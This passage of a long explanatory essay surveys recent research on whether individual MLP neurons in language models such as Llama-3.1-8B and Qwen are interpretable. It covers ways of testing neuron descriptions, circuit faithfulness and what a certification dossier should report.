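In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically. Its most generous measure classed about 1.7% of them as interpretable. Three years later, he estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. He attributes the increase to better tools and newer models. Both have probably helped, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different procedures.

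Cammarata presents the newer figure as tentative. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and the Qwen audits preliminary. He writes that the share depends on layer depth, how weak an activation is counted, and what is considered a single thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one. He took the number out of a draft, but put it back because early reviewers felt unanchored without it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the whole essay little more than a hunch.

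One neuron in the essay shows why the count depends so much on weak activations. It fires most strongly on text about the *Titanic*, and more weakly on text about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Counting the weaker activations gives the neuron several related jobs instead of one. Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, based only on strong activations in small samples that he examined more closely. Not being an arbitrary mixture is a weaker property than having one job, since a neuron with four related jobs would also qualify.

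The same neuron shows how an audit can make a network look worse than it is. An automated tool had listed some of the neuron's jobs as unrelated, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. The correction seems right, but a reviewer who may look both backwards and forwards has more chances to find connections, including false ones.

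If Cammarata's rates held for Llama-3.1-8B, nobody would yet understand 2 to 4% of its 917,504 poles, or about 18,000 to 37,000 of them.

### What the strong firings do

The companion paper, by Tigges, Cammarata and three others, replaces much of this personal judgement with measurements of a single open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers began with three ways in which neurons could have proved impossible to interpret. Neurons might have no identifiable role except in groups, they might fire strongly on inputs that no short description could cover, or any descriptions might be too vague to predict their behaviour.

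Tigges and colleagues first asked how much of the network's activity matters. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP blocks contains many small networks ("experts"), a router that selects a few of them for each token, and a shared expert that is always on. According to inneratom-ai, the selected experts have a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations, set the other 92.2% to zero and left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%.

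If the model had a loss of 2.0 before the change, it typically gave the correct next token a probability of *e*⁻², or 13.5%. An increase of 2.9% takes the loss to 2.058 and the probability to 12.8%. The model gets slightly worse on average, though the damage could be larger on a few unusual tokens.

In the worst result against neurons, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron a score of 0 out of 14, but they had deliberately sampled its weak firings as well as its strong ones. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and that people can also describe these firings most precisely. If the model makes little use of the weaker firings, it matters less that they look incoherent. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) likewise found that the top neuron activations explain most of a model's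 computation.

There are two reasons not to dismiss the weak firings altogether. First, the 92.2% figure overstates how much of the network was idle, because the shared expert kept all its neurons. Counting those, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, according to inneratom-ai, who have since repeated the measurement on other models. Second, Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations. These are presumably the firings in which the gate sum and the up-projection are both negative, as in OLMo's "again" neuron. Such firings are always weak because the gate is nearly closed, so selecting neurons by strength alone would tend to remove them.

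#### Sorting firings by what they are for

Next, Tigges and colleagues counted each neuron's roles. *NeuronScope* had done this by grouping the texts that make a neuron fire, but texts that look unrelated can require the same computation. Tigges and colleagues therefore grouped each neuron's firings by what the network was computing at the time.

They traced which earlier neurons drove a given firing and which later neurons used the result, and called this set of connections a subcircuit. They then clustered the subcircuits, grouping firings with similar causes and uses, and treated each cluster as one "mode" of the neuron. testingthewaters describes a mode as a context in which the neuron fires, paired with a reason for the firing.

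Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The others had only a few important modes. In one example, a neuron for "Colorado" has a rare mode for "Tornado". Both words end in "-ado", so this could be an offshoot of the kind Cammarata describes, though this is a guess. The paper also includes two case studies of how the model distinguishes a neuron's different meanings. These matter because a neuron with a second meaning is easier to understand if we can see which meaning the rest of the network is using.

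The counts still depend on how similar researchers decide two subcircuits must be to belong to one mode, and a looser standard gives fewer modes. But researchers are now comparing connections that another team could trace for itself, which is an improvement on judging whether foxes and flames seem alike. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

#### Predicting a neuron from its description

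Finally, the team had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe each one. A separate model, the judge, then had to use each description in several ways.

In the simplest test, the judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but this comparison is easy because random text is rarely related to the neuron's subject.

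A harder test asked for the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers ablated the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put the judge's simulated activations in its place to see how much of the damage they repaired. They scored the result as a share of what was achievable:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{damage that the simulated activations repaired}}{\text{most damage that a simulation could have repaired}}$$

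The score was 73%. For example, if ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and the best possible simulation could undo 0.008 of that, this score would mean that the judge's simulation undid about 0.006. The test usefully gives more weight to errors that affect the model's loss more. But it covers only strong firings, so it can't show that the descriptions also work for weak ones.

The judge also had to write text that would make the neuron fire. Its texts produced stronger activations than any the team had observed in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that causes the neuron to fire, because text based on a coincidental pattern would be unlikely to activate it so strongly. But a description that mentioned only the neuron's main trigger could pass this test, so the test provides little assurance about rare triggers.

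These results are much better than the 2023 work suggested, but they come from one model and from the company that had argued for the conclusion a few weeks earlier. testingthewaters found the work well thought through, but notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques would apply to those labs' models, whose architectures aren't public.

### Reading a neuron by what it adds

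Two weeks after the Goodfire paper, Shone and Dunlap, researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They start from the fact that a neuron can only add multiples of one fixed output vector. Researchers use steering vectors to push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction, and Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because the context determines whether the neuron adds its vector and how strongly.

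To find out what the fixed vector means, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens as a way to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one fixed conversion for each layer. Applying the conversion to a neuron's output vector produces a list of the words that the vector promotes.

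Shone and Dunlap used this to revisit three objections to interpreting single neurons. The most familiar is that a single neuron fires on unrelated inputs. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, Llama's "John" neuron looks polysemantic because it fires in two unrelated contexts, but it contributes the same name in both.

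Another objection is that layers seem to represent concepts differently, so someone who had learned to read one layer would have to start again at the next. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This makes sense because every layer adds to the same residual stream. A reader could therefore use one dictionary of what outputs mean for most of the network.

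The remaining objection is that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, which earlier researchers took as a sign that no single neuron's contribution would make sense. Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are spread across many neurons. But they find that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can follow how the model reaches its answer through several paths at once.

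The 1% figure is the share of cases in which a neuron's contribution mixed two concepts. It doesn't measure how many situations trigger the neuron. Someone can know that a neuron adds "John" without knowing when it will do so, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured this gap in 2025. For a certifier who wants to know whether a warning will sound at 500 feet, what triggers the warning matters at least as much as the warning itself.

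The 1% figure also depends on the lens, because an average can hide a vector that has different effects in different contexts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar positions, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Repeating the 1% measurement with the improved version would show how much the figure depends on the lens.

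### Why superposition might stop at the residual stream

Readable neurons are a theoretical puzzle, because the mathematics of superposition is sound and a language model has far more to store than it has neurons. Linsefors (2026) offers a possible explanation in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She thinks a typical transformer does use something like superposition, but only in the residual stream.

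One of her reasons is that overlap is much more necessary in the residual stream than in the neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions for each token, and all 458,752 MLP neurons write to it, about 112 for every dimension. If each neuron contributed something different, the contributions would have to overlap. The need is smaller in the neurons because every layer has a new set of 14,336.

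Another reason is noise. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 100 other features are active at full strength, their combined interference with any one feature is typically about √100 × 0.016, or 0.16. A neuron that detects a feature of strength 1 would receive about 1 ± 0.16, which is tolerable. If the neurons also stored their results in superposition, each layer would add more interference, and the errors could build up over 32 layers. A network could use some of its neurons to correct these errors, but Linsefors expects that this would probably not be worthwhile.

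If she is right, some of the weak firings that puzzled annotators may be interference. A neuron that reads from a crowded stream will pick up traces, usually faint, of features unrelated to its role. That would fit the finding by Tigges and colleagues that strong firings are easier to describe and more important to the model.

Linsefors also cites evidence from VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into components. It found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Under superposition, one would expect more components than neurons, so this result supports her view, provided that the method doesn't miss many components.

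She limits the claim to well-trained networks at or near full capacity, since a network with room to spare doesn't require superposition anywhere. Even without superposition, a neuron may not be readable. The neuron that Bricken and colleagues constructed fired in two unrelated situations without any superposition, because that lowered the loss. Ruling out superposition in the MLP layers would remove the main theoretical reason to expect incoherent neurons, but only experiments can show how many neurons are coherent.

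Linsefors recognises that she has to explain how a model can store more facts than it has neurons. The results on fact recall suggest that a fact doesn't need a neuron to itself. Neurons for "basketball", "Chicago" and "1990s" could together favour the name "Michael Jordan", and each could also help with thousands of other facts. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B contains about 5 × 10¹⁸ different sets of five neurons, so there are plenty of combinations. Some researchers would call this superposition too, because the layer represents more facts than it has dimensions. But each neuron here makes a contribution that a person could understand, unlike in the kind of superposition that worried Olah and colleagues, where a fact is stored in neurons unrelated to it.

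## How to test a description of a neuron

People can study the same neuron and disagree about whether it has been interpreted, because they hold descriptions to different standards. The least demanding test is to check that the description fits the inputs that make the neuron fire most. The most demanding is to change the neuron's activation and see whether the model's output changes as the description predicts. A description can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so a figure for the share of interpretable neurons means little until we know which test produced it.

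### Looking at the strongest firings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that a description of a neuron can be badly wrong if it is based only on the inputs that activate the neuron most. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model, and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that gave a unit its highest values. On questions from the website Quora, unit 221 seemed to detect people asking what a song means. On sentences from Wikipedia, its top examples began with a date and reported an event, such as a stadium plan or an air battle. In novels, its top examples described somebody taking out an object, such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the description it suggested.

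Unit 221 was not unusual, since units showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single units, 82% of the sets for random directions, and only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences are close together, so the ten furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of texts also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in one collection have little in common with the furthest in another. A clear pattern among the top examples may therefore depend as much on the choice of texts as on the unit.

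The units in this study were coordinates of BERT's final output vector, like the hidden-state units that Haider and colleagues examined, so the result is weak evidence about MLP neurons. But the problem with the test is general. One precaution is to draw examples from several sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that predict a particular next token, and each set of top passages came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed corpus.

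In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert's neurons may look selective only because the router has already sorted the text. inneratom-ai checked this in two models by sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The check did not include the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

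Random directions and shuffled texts are useful because they show how often a method finds meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis, which tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, found regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. A good description of a neuron should outperform those the same procedure produces for an untrained network.

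### Predicting activations

A harder test is to use the description to predict the neuron's activations on new text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

1. GPT-4 read passages that made the neuron fire strongly, with the activation next to each token, and wrote a short explanation.
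2. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and some text, and guessed the activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

If *s* is the simulated activation on a token, *a* is the real one, and a bar marks an average over all the tokens, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum (s - \bar{s})(a - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum (s - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum (a - \bar{a})^2}}$$

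A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means they don't track it at all. The scale of the guesses doesn't matter, so a simulation that guessed half the true activation everywhere would still score 1.

Most neurons scored poorly. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), reports that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. The 1.7% that Cammarata now quotes as the interpretable share comes from the project that produced these scores.

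These scores depend on GPT-4 as well as on the neurons. A low score can mean that the neuron is incoherent, that GPT-4 wrote a bad explanation, or that it wrote a good one and then applied it badly. When a score is high, Feldhus and Kopf note, it is hard to tell whether the description is good or the simulating model is just good at spotting patterns.

The choice of description can greatly change a neuron's score. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce generated many candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. One neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fired on a notice to shareholders, a Russian sentence about datasets and an Italian one about black holes. The candidate "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01,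 while another that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB" scored 0.86. An explainer that guessed only once would probably have made this simple neuron look uninterpretable. This supports Cammarata's claim that poor tools account for some of the earlier failures.

Choi and colleagues also trained a small model to do the simulating, which was much cheaper than prompting a large one. They described both poles of every neuron, which matters for neurons such as one that responds to the American West Coast at one pole and the East at the other. Their method cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for all 458,752 neurons in the model. The descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote.

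A correlation score of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activations. The descriptions also came entirely from the strongest activations. Choi and colleagues say that the behaviours they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker activations, which the descriptions might not cover.

### False alarms and misses

A description can be wrong by predicting a firing that doesn't happen (a false alarm) or by failing to predict one that does (a miss). *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains why the simulation score is poor at catching false alarms.

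Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description says "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. Bills and colleagues scored each description on five passages with top activations and five random ones. The top passages all contain "2000", so the description handles them perfectly. The mistake shows up only if one of the random passages happens to contain "2001". If a fraction *q* of passages do, the probability of that is

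$$1 - (1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If "2001" appears in one passage in 1,000, the test catches the error about 0.5% of the time. Choi and colleagues used 20 top passages but still only five random ones, so their scores have the same weakness.

Huang and colleagues therefore looked for errors deliberately. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that, by their count, had scored at least 0.8. To find false alarms, they had a language model write sentences containing words that fitted each description. To find misses, they searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and checked whether the description covered it. (One of the team was Christopher Potts, the Stanford critic of Cammarata's essay.)

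Only 64% of the words that fitted a description made the neuron fire, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the text that made it fire. One neuron's description was "years, specifically four-digit years", but it fired on 1959 and not on 2003. Another was described as responding to reflexive pronouns, but it fired on "themselves" and not on "herself". Even within this top group, the original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy, so they did not help to identify the better descriptions.

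This is strong evidence against relying on the descriptions from 2023, but weaker evidence against the neurons being interpretable, because a better explainer might have noticed that the "years" neuron ignored 2003. The test also counted any activation above zero, however weak, as a firing, which probably made the misses look worse than a stricter cutoff would have.

#### When firings are rare

Even small error rates can make a description misleading, because most neurons seldom fire strongly. For illustration, take a neuron that fires strongly on one passage in 1,000. Its description is 95% sensitive, meaning it catches 95% of the firings, and 95% specific, meaning it correctly rules out 95% of the passages where the neuron doesn't fire. In a million passages, the results would be:

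| | Neuron fires strongly | Neuron does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description predicts a firing | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Description predicts none | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The neuron actually fires on only 950 of the 50,900 passages that the description flags, or about 2%. In a test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, the same description would be right 95% of the time, and the neuron would fire on 95% of the passages it flagged. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report against random text doesn't measure how often their descriptions would raise false alarms in ordinary use.

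An assessor with access to the model can measure directly when a neuron fires. A description matters when the assessor has to reason about inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose a neuron described as "requests for drug doses" makes the model more cautious, and a developer argues that it protects users who make such requests. At the error rates in the table, the neuron would stay inactive on about 98% of the passages that fit its description, so the protection would usually be missing.

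Misses matter more for a neuron that makes the model less cautious. If its description is "obviously fictional stories", the 50 firings outside the description make the model less cautious with text that is not obviously fictional. The neuron fires this way on only one in 20,000 passages, but a widely used model handles a great many passages.

For nine in ten flags to be correct in this example, the description can raise a false alarm on at most about one in 9,500 of the passages where the neuron doesn't fire. Showing this with 95% confidence would take more than 28,000 such passages with no false alarms. If only five random passages are tested and none raises a false alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%.

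Testers also have to choose which passages to use. testingthewaters argues that the test of a theory is whether it predicts unfamiliar cases, and suggests testing descriptions on nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts, strings known to make models behave oddly, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. These texts are rare in a web corpus, so a description could fail on all of them and still have an excellent average score. An assessor would care about jailbreaks far out of proportion to their frequency. Near misses are also worth including, such as 2003 where it isn't a year for a neuron that supposedly detects years, because descriptions are most likely to fail on them.

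### Changing the neuron

A description might predict a neuron's activations perfectly even if the model doesn't use them. To test whether the neuron matters, researchers have to intervene on it. Huang and colleagues did this by swapping activations between prompts. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They would run that prompt again, but replace the activation of a supposed "years" neuron with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

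They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer. They also swapped groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept, such as numbers, verbs or places. On most tasks, neurons with high-scoring descriptions had about as much effect as neurons picked at random. Neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers had somewhat more effect than random ones.

When Huang and colleagues instead picked neurons by how selectively they fired on the relevant words, the swaps had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the most selective 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the total effect. The network did contain neurons that mattered, but selecting by description had missed them.

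The failure of the single swaps is weaker evidence against the descriptions than it seems. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons contribute to a typical fact, so nearly all of them will fail a test that requires the whole answer to change. A fairer test would measure whether the predicted word's score moves in the right direction, and by more than it does when researchers change other neurons in the layer.

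The descriptions were also about when neurons fire, which doesn't show what effect they have. Huang and colleagues point out that an early neuron might detect a number while a later one compares two numbers, though both could be described as "numerical values". Llama's "John" neuron is another example, because its automated description in the Transluce database doesn't mention "John". Testing a neuron's effect requires starting with a description of that effect.

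The size of the intervention matters too. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post about Gemma-2-2B, estimates a neuron's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. The estimate works well for finding influential neurons but overestimates the effect of larger changes, partly because later parts of the network react. Testing a neuron with one large change may therefore be a poor way to learn what it does within its normal range.

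Researchers still test descriptions by intervention much less often than by simulation. Feldhus and Kopf list eleven studies that used simulation and three that used intervention or steering. One of the three, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), studied the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Newer work on neurons makes more use of intervention. Tigges and colleagues put simulated activations back into the model to see how much damage they repaired, which tests the prediction and its importance together. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs, and found that these neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

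### What counts as one concept

Researchers can agree on all the measurements and still disagree about how many neurons are readable, because they have to decide when two meanings count as the same. Llama's "John" neuron has two meanings if they count by input and one if they count by output. This difference in counting helps explain why NeuronScope found so many more meanings than Shone and Dunlap did.

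The activation threshold also changes the count, as it did for Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron. He thinks including weak activations mostly adds related subjects and rarely makes a legible neuron illegible.

Researchers can also set the threshold in more than one way. Suppose they keep everything above the 97th percentile, which is 3% of tokens. A neuron that responds to something on one token in 10,000 would then have 300 tokens above the threshold for every real firing, and nearly all of them would be noise. A neuron that responds to something on 10% of tokens would lose 70% of its firings. Researchers could instead set the threshold at a fraction of each neuron's strongest activation, but then a single unusually strong firing can move it. Cammarata is wary of imposing one standard on all neurons, and these examples suggest he is right to be. Unfortunately, the lack of a common standard also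 makes figures like his 90% hard for anyone else to reproduce.

Cammarata doesn't think much depends on what counts as one thing, and for an assessor he is mostly right about the number of concepts. "Fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars" is a usable description if it is accurate, whether or not a single word covers both. Precise wording matters too, because a vague description can make almost any neuron look as if it has one concept. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the 2023 descriptions. They ask whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or just the ingredients of a pizza. Nobody can count the description's errors without knowing which it means. Huang and colleagues suggest writing descriptions in a formal language, such as a programming language, which would also suit certifiers who are used to checking code.

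The choice of threshold matters because the model may use the firings below it. OLMo's "again" neuron, for example, did something sensible in a range that a search for strong firings would have missed. inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% claim. The study would be most useful if it reported the share of readable neurons at several thresholds and the rules used for merging concepts.

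### What a dossier should report

A developer who submits neuron descriptions as evidence should give the assessor enough detail to repeat the tests. An entry might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Neuron and pole | Layer 20, neuron 1,234, positive pole |
| When it fires | On the last digit of a year from 1980 to 1989 |
| What it adds | Raises the score of "eighties" |
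| Threshold | Activation above 2, which occurs in 1 passage in 1,000 |
| Effect above the threshold | 85% of the neuron's total effect on the model's loss |
| Misses | 12 of 400 firings (3%) |
| False alarms | 9 of 30,000 passages without a firing (0.03%) |
| Correct flags at the natural rate | About 76% |
| Test texts | Web pages, chats, code, system prompts, jailbreaks and nonsense, with separate results for each |
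| Intervention | Ablation lowered the score of "eighties" in 170 of 200 passages, against 104 of 200 for other neurons in the layer |
| Baseline | Results of the same procedure on random directions and an untrained copy of the network |
| Authorship | Which models wrote and judged the description, and how many candidates they tried |

The number of candidates matters, as it did in the salmon experiment, because the best of 25 guesses will look good partly by luck. The final test therefore has to use passages that weren't used to choose that guess.

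Nobody could check every entry this thoroughly. Testing all 917,504 poles of Llama-3.1-8B on 30,000 passages each would take more than 27 billion judgements. A more realistic plan would be to require full entries for the neurons that the developer's safety argument relies on and for a random sample of the others. The assessor should draw that sample, and the developer should list every neuron in it for which no adequate description was found.

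## How much of a model's behaviour the readable neurons explain

Accurate descriptions of every neuron could still explain little of what a model does. A neuron that promotes the word "eighties" may be easy to interpret, but the model's next word also depends on thousands of other neurons and on the attention blocks. To find out how much the readable parts explain, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected units that carry out an identifiable computation. They check whether the model still behaves normally when only the circuit is working.

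### A few hundred neurons for one task

Arora and colleagues ran this check on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. If *m* is the model's score for "are" after "The parents" minus its score for "is", and *C* is a circuit, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{only } C \text{ working}) - m(\text{nothing working})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing working})}$$

If the difference is 5 in the whole model, 1 with every candidate unit ablated and 4.6 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. Completeness is the same fraction, calculated with the circuit ablated and the other units working. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it produces the full difference without the other units, and a completeness of 0, because ablating it lowers the difference as much as ablating every candidate unit.

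About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. These circuits were as small as the ones the team built from sparse autoencoder features. Those features had done better in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers had compared them with the output vector of the MLP block instead of the neurons in the middle of it. Switching to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and estimating each unit's influence more accurately closed the remaining gap.

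The task is very narrow, though. The sentences follow four templates, and the circuit only has to carry the difference between singular and plural. Arora and colleagues set the ablated units to their average values. Those averages probably still supply much of what the sentences have in common. Their 200 neurons explain why the model prefers "are" to "is", but not why it expects a verb at all.

A reviewer would also need to know how the neurons are connected. When the team started from the 1,000 most influential neurons and removed connections, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%. Checking the connections for this one grammatical rule, at a minute each, would take a reviewer about ten months of full-time work.

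Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then scaled each group's activations up or down. The model's top answer changed as expected for five of the groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

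Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that a single neuron can have a role that people can describe and test. The six-group account is weaker evidence, because the team chose 23 neurons partly for their readable descriptions and left out 234 others that had passed the same influence threshold. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

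### Searching without choosing the task

Researchers who choose a task in advance may choose one that happens to have a simple circuit. Igor Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire avoided this in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* by searching for groups of neurons first and working out what they did afterwards:

1. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus a smaller set aimed at behaviours such as code and quiz answers.
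2. For each prompt, they estimated every neuron's influence on the most likely next token and kept the top five neurons in each layer.
3. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
4. A clustering algorithm divided the linked neurons into groups, at six settings from coarse to fine. The team kept groups of up to 128 neurons.
5. They tested the groups on about ten million new prompts.

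The influence estimate in step 2 is

$$a = \left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y} \mid x)}{\partial h} \right|$$

where *h* is the neuron's activation and *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) is the probability of the model's top token *ŷ* after prompt *x*. A neuron scores highly if it is active and a small change in its activation would change the prediction.

To measure how far an ablation changed a prediction, the team used KL divergence, which compares the probabilities *p* of all possible next tokens before the ablation with the probabilities *q* afterwards:

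$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero if the model's predictions don't change. If the model was originally certain of one token, the divergence is −ln *q*, where *q* is that token's new probability. A divergence of 0.7 would then mean that this probability fell from 100% to about 50%, and 0.2 would mean that it fell to about 82%.

Shilov and colleagues used these two values as thresholds. A group had to be necessary, meaning that ablating it changed the prediction by at least 0.7. It also had to be sufficient, meaning that ablating the other MLP neurons in the same layers changed the prediction by no more than 0.2. Ablating the group and the other neurons together had to change the prediction by at least 0.7. Without this last test, a group could look sufficient because its layers didn't matter for that prompt. When ablating the other neurons,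 the team left intact 17 "always-on" neurons, which were influential on more than a fifth of prompts.

#### Six neurons for "an"

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The team tested this group on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", whether or not it had passed the tests on them.

| Neurons ablated in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in probability of the top token |
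|---|---|---|
| The six in the group | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the group and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers account for nearly all of these layers' contribution to the prediction. Ablating six random neurons instead had almost no effect on most prompts. Phrases such as "to give you an example" were an exception, since the model often completed them correctly without the group.

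Oddly, ablating the six neurons does more damage than ablating nearly everything in their layers. The remaining neurons may promote words that fit the meaning but not the grammar. For example, the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" is normally "essential", but when the six neurons are ablated, it becomes "crucial".

The six neurons are sufficient only for their layers' contribution to the prediction, and could not produce the sentence on their own. The attention blocks and the other 26 layers still work normally, and the ablations affect only the last token of the prompt, so everything the model has computed about earlier words remains available.

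The other groups include nine neurons that control whether "is" or "are" follows "there" and seven that help copy a filename from earlier in the text. Another 42 help with multiplication. When the team ablated these neurons, the model completed "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47.

### One prompt in ten

The groups passed all the tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. A prompt counts if a group accounts for the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers, so this figure does not mean that the team had explained a tenth of the model's behaviour. Coverage falls to 8.7% if one group has to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve.

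Some prompts would pass by chance because the team tried many groups and combinations of layers. To estimate how many, they shuffled neurons between groups while keeping each group's size and layers the same. The shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups in the same experiment. The shuffled groups still contained influential neurons, so the difference comes from which neurons the method grouped together.

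The true share could be well above 10.3%, which Shilov and colleagues say is not an upper limit on how much behaviour small groups can explain. Their method misses groups that work across several token positions, such as neurons that read the numbers in "2+5=" and pass them on to neurons at the equals sign. At each setting, it also assigns every neuron to only one group, although a neuron may belong to several. But the figure gives no reason to assume that the rest of the model's behaviour is equally simple.

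For a certifier, it matters which behaviours are in the 10.3%. The team had a language model sort 5,281 groups by function, but cautioned that the model's labels might be wrong or too broad.

| Function | Share of groups | Share of covered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completing common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing particular words | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
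| Completing parts of words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Topic vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Recall, copying and arithmetic | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

These groups all came from a single clustering setting, which covered 5.7% of prompts, so recall, copying and arithmetic accounted for fewer than two prompts in a thousand. Groups that mostly finish stock phrases and close brackets offer little help to an assessor who wants to know why a model recommended a particular drug dose. The choice of prompts partly explains this, because ordinary web text contains many stock phrases and few decisions that anyone would need to certify.

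### Why removing one neuron changes so little

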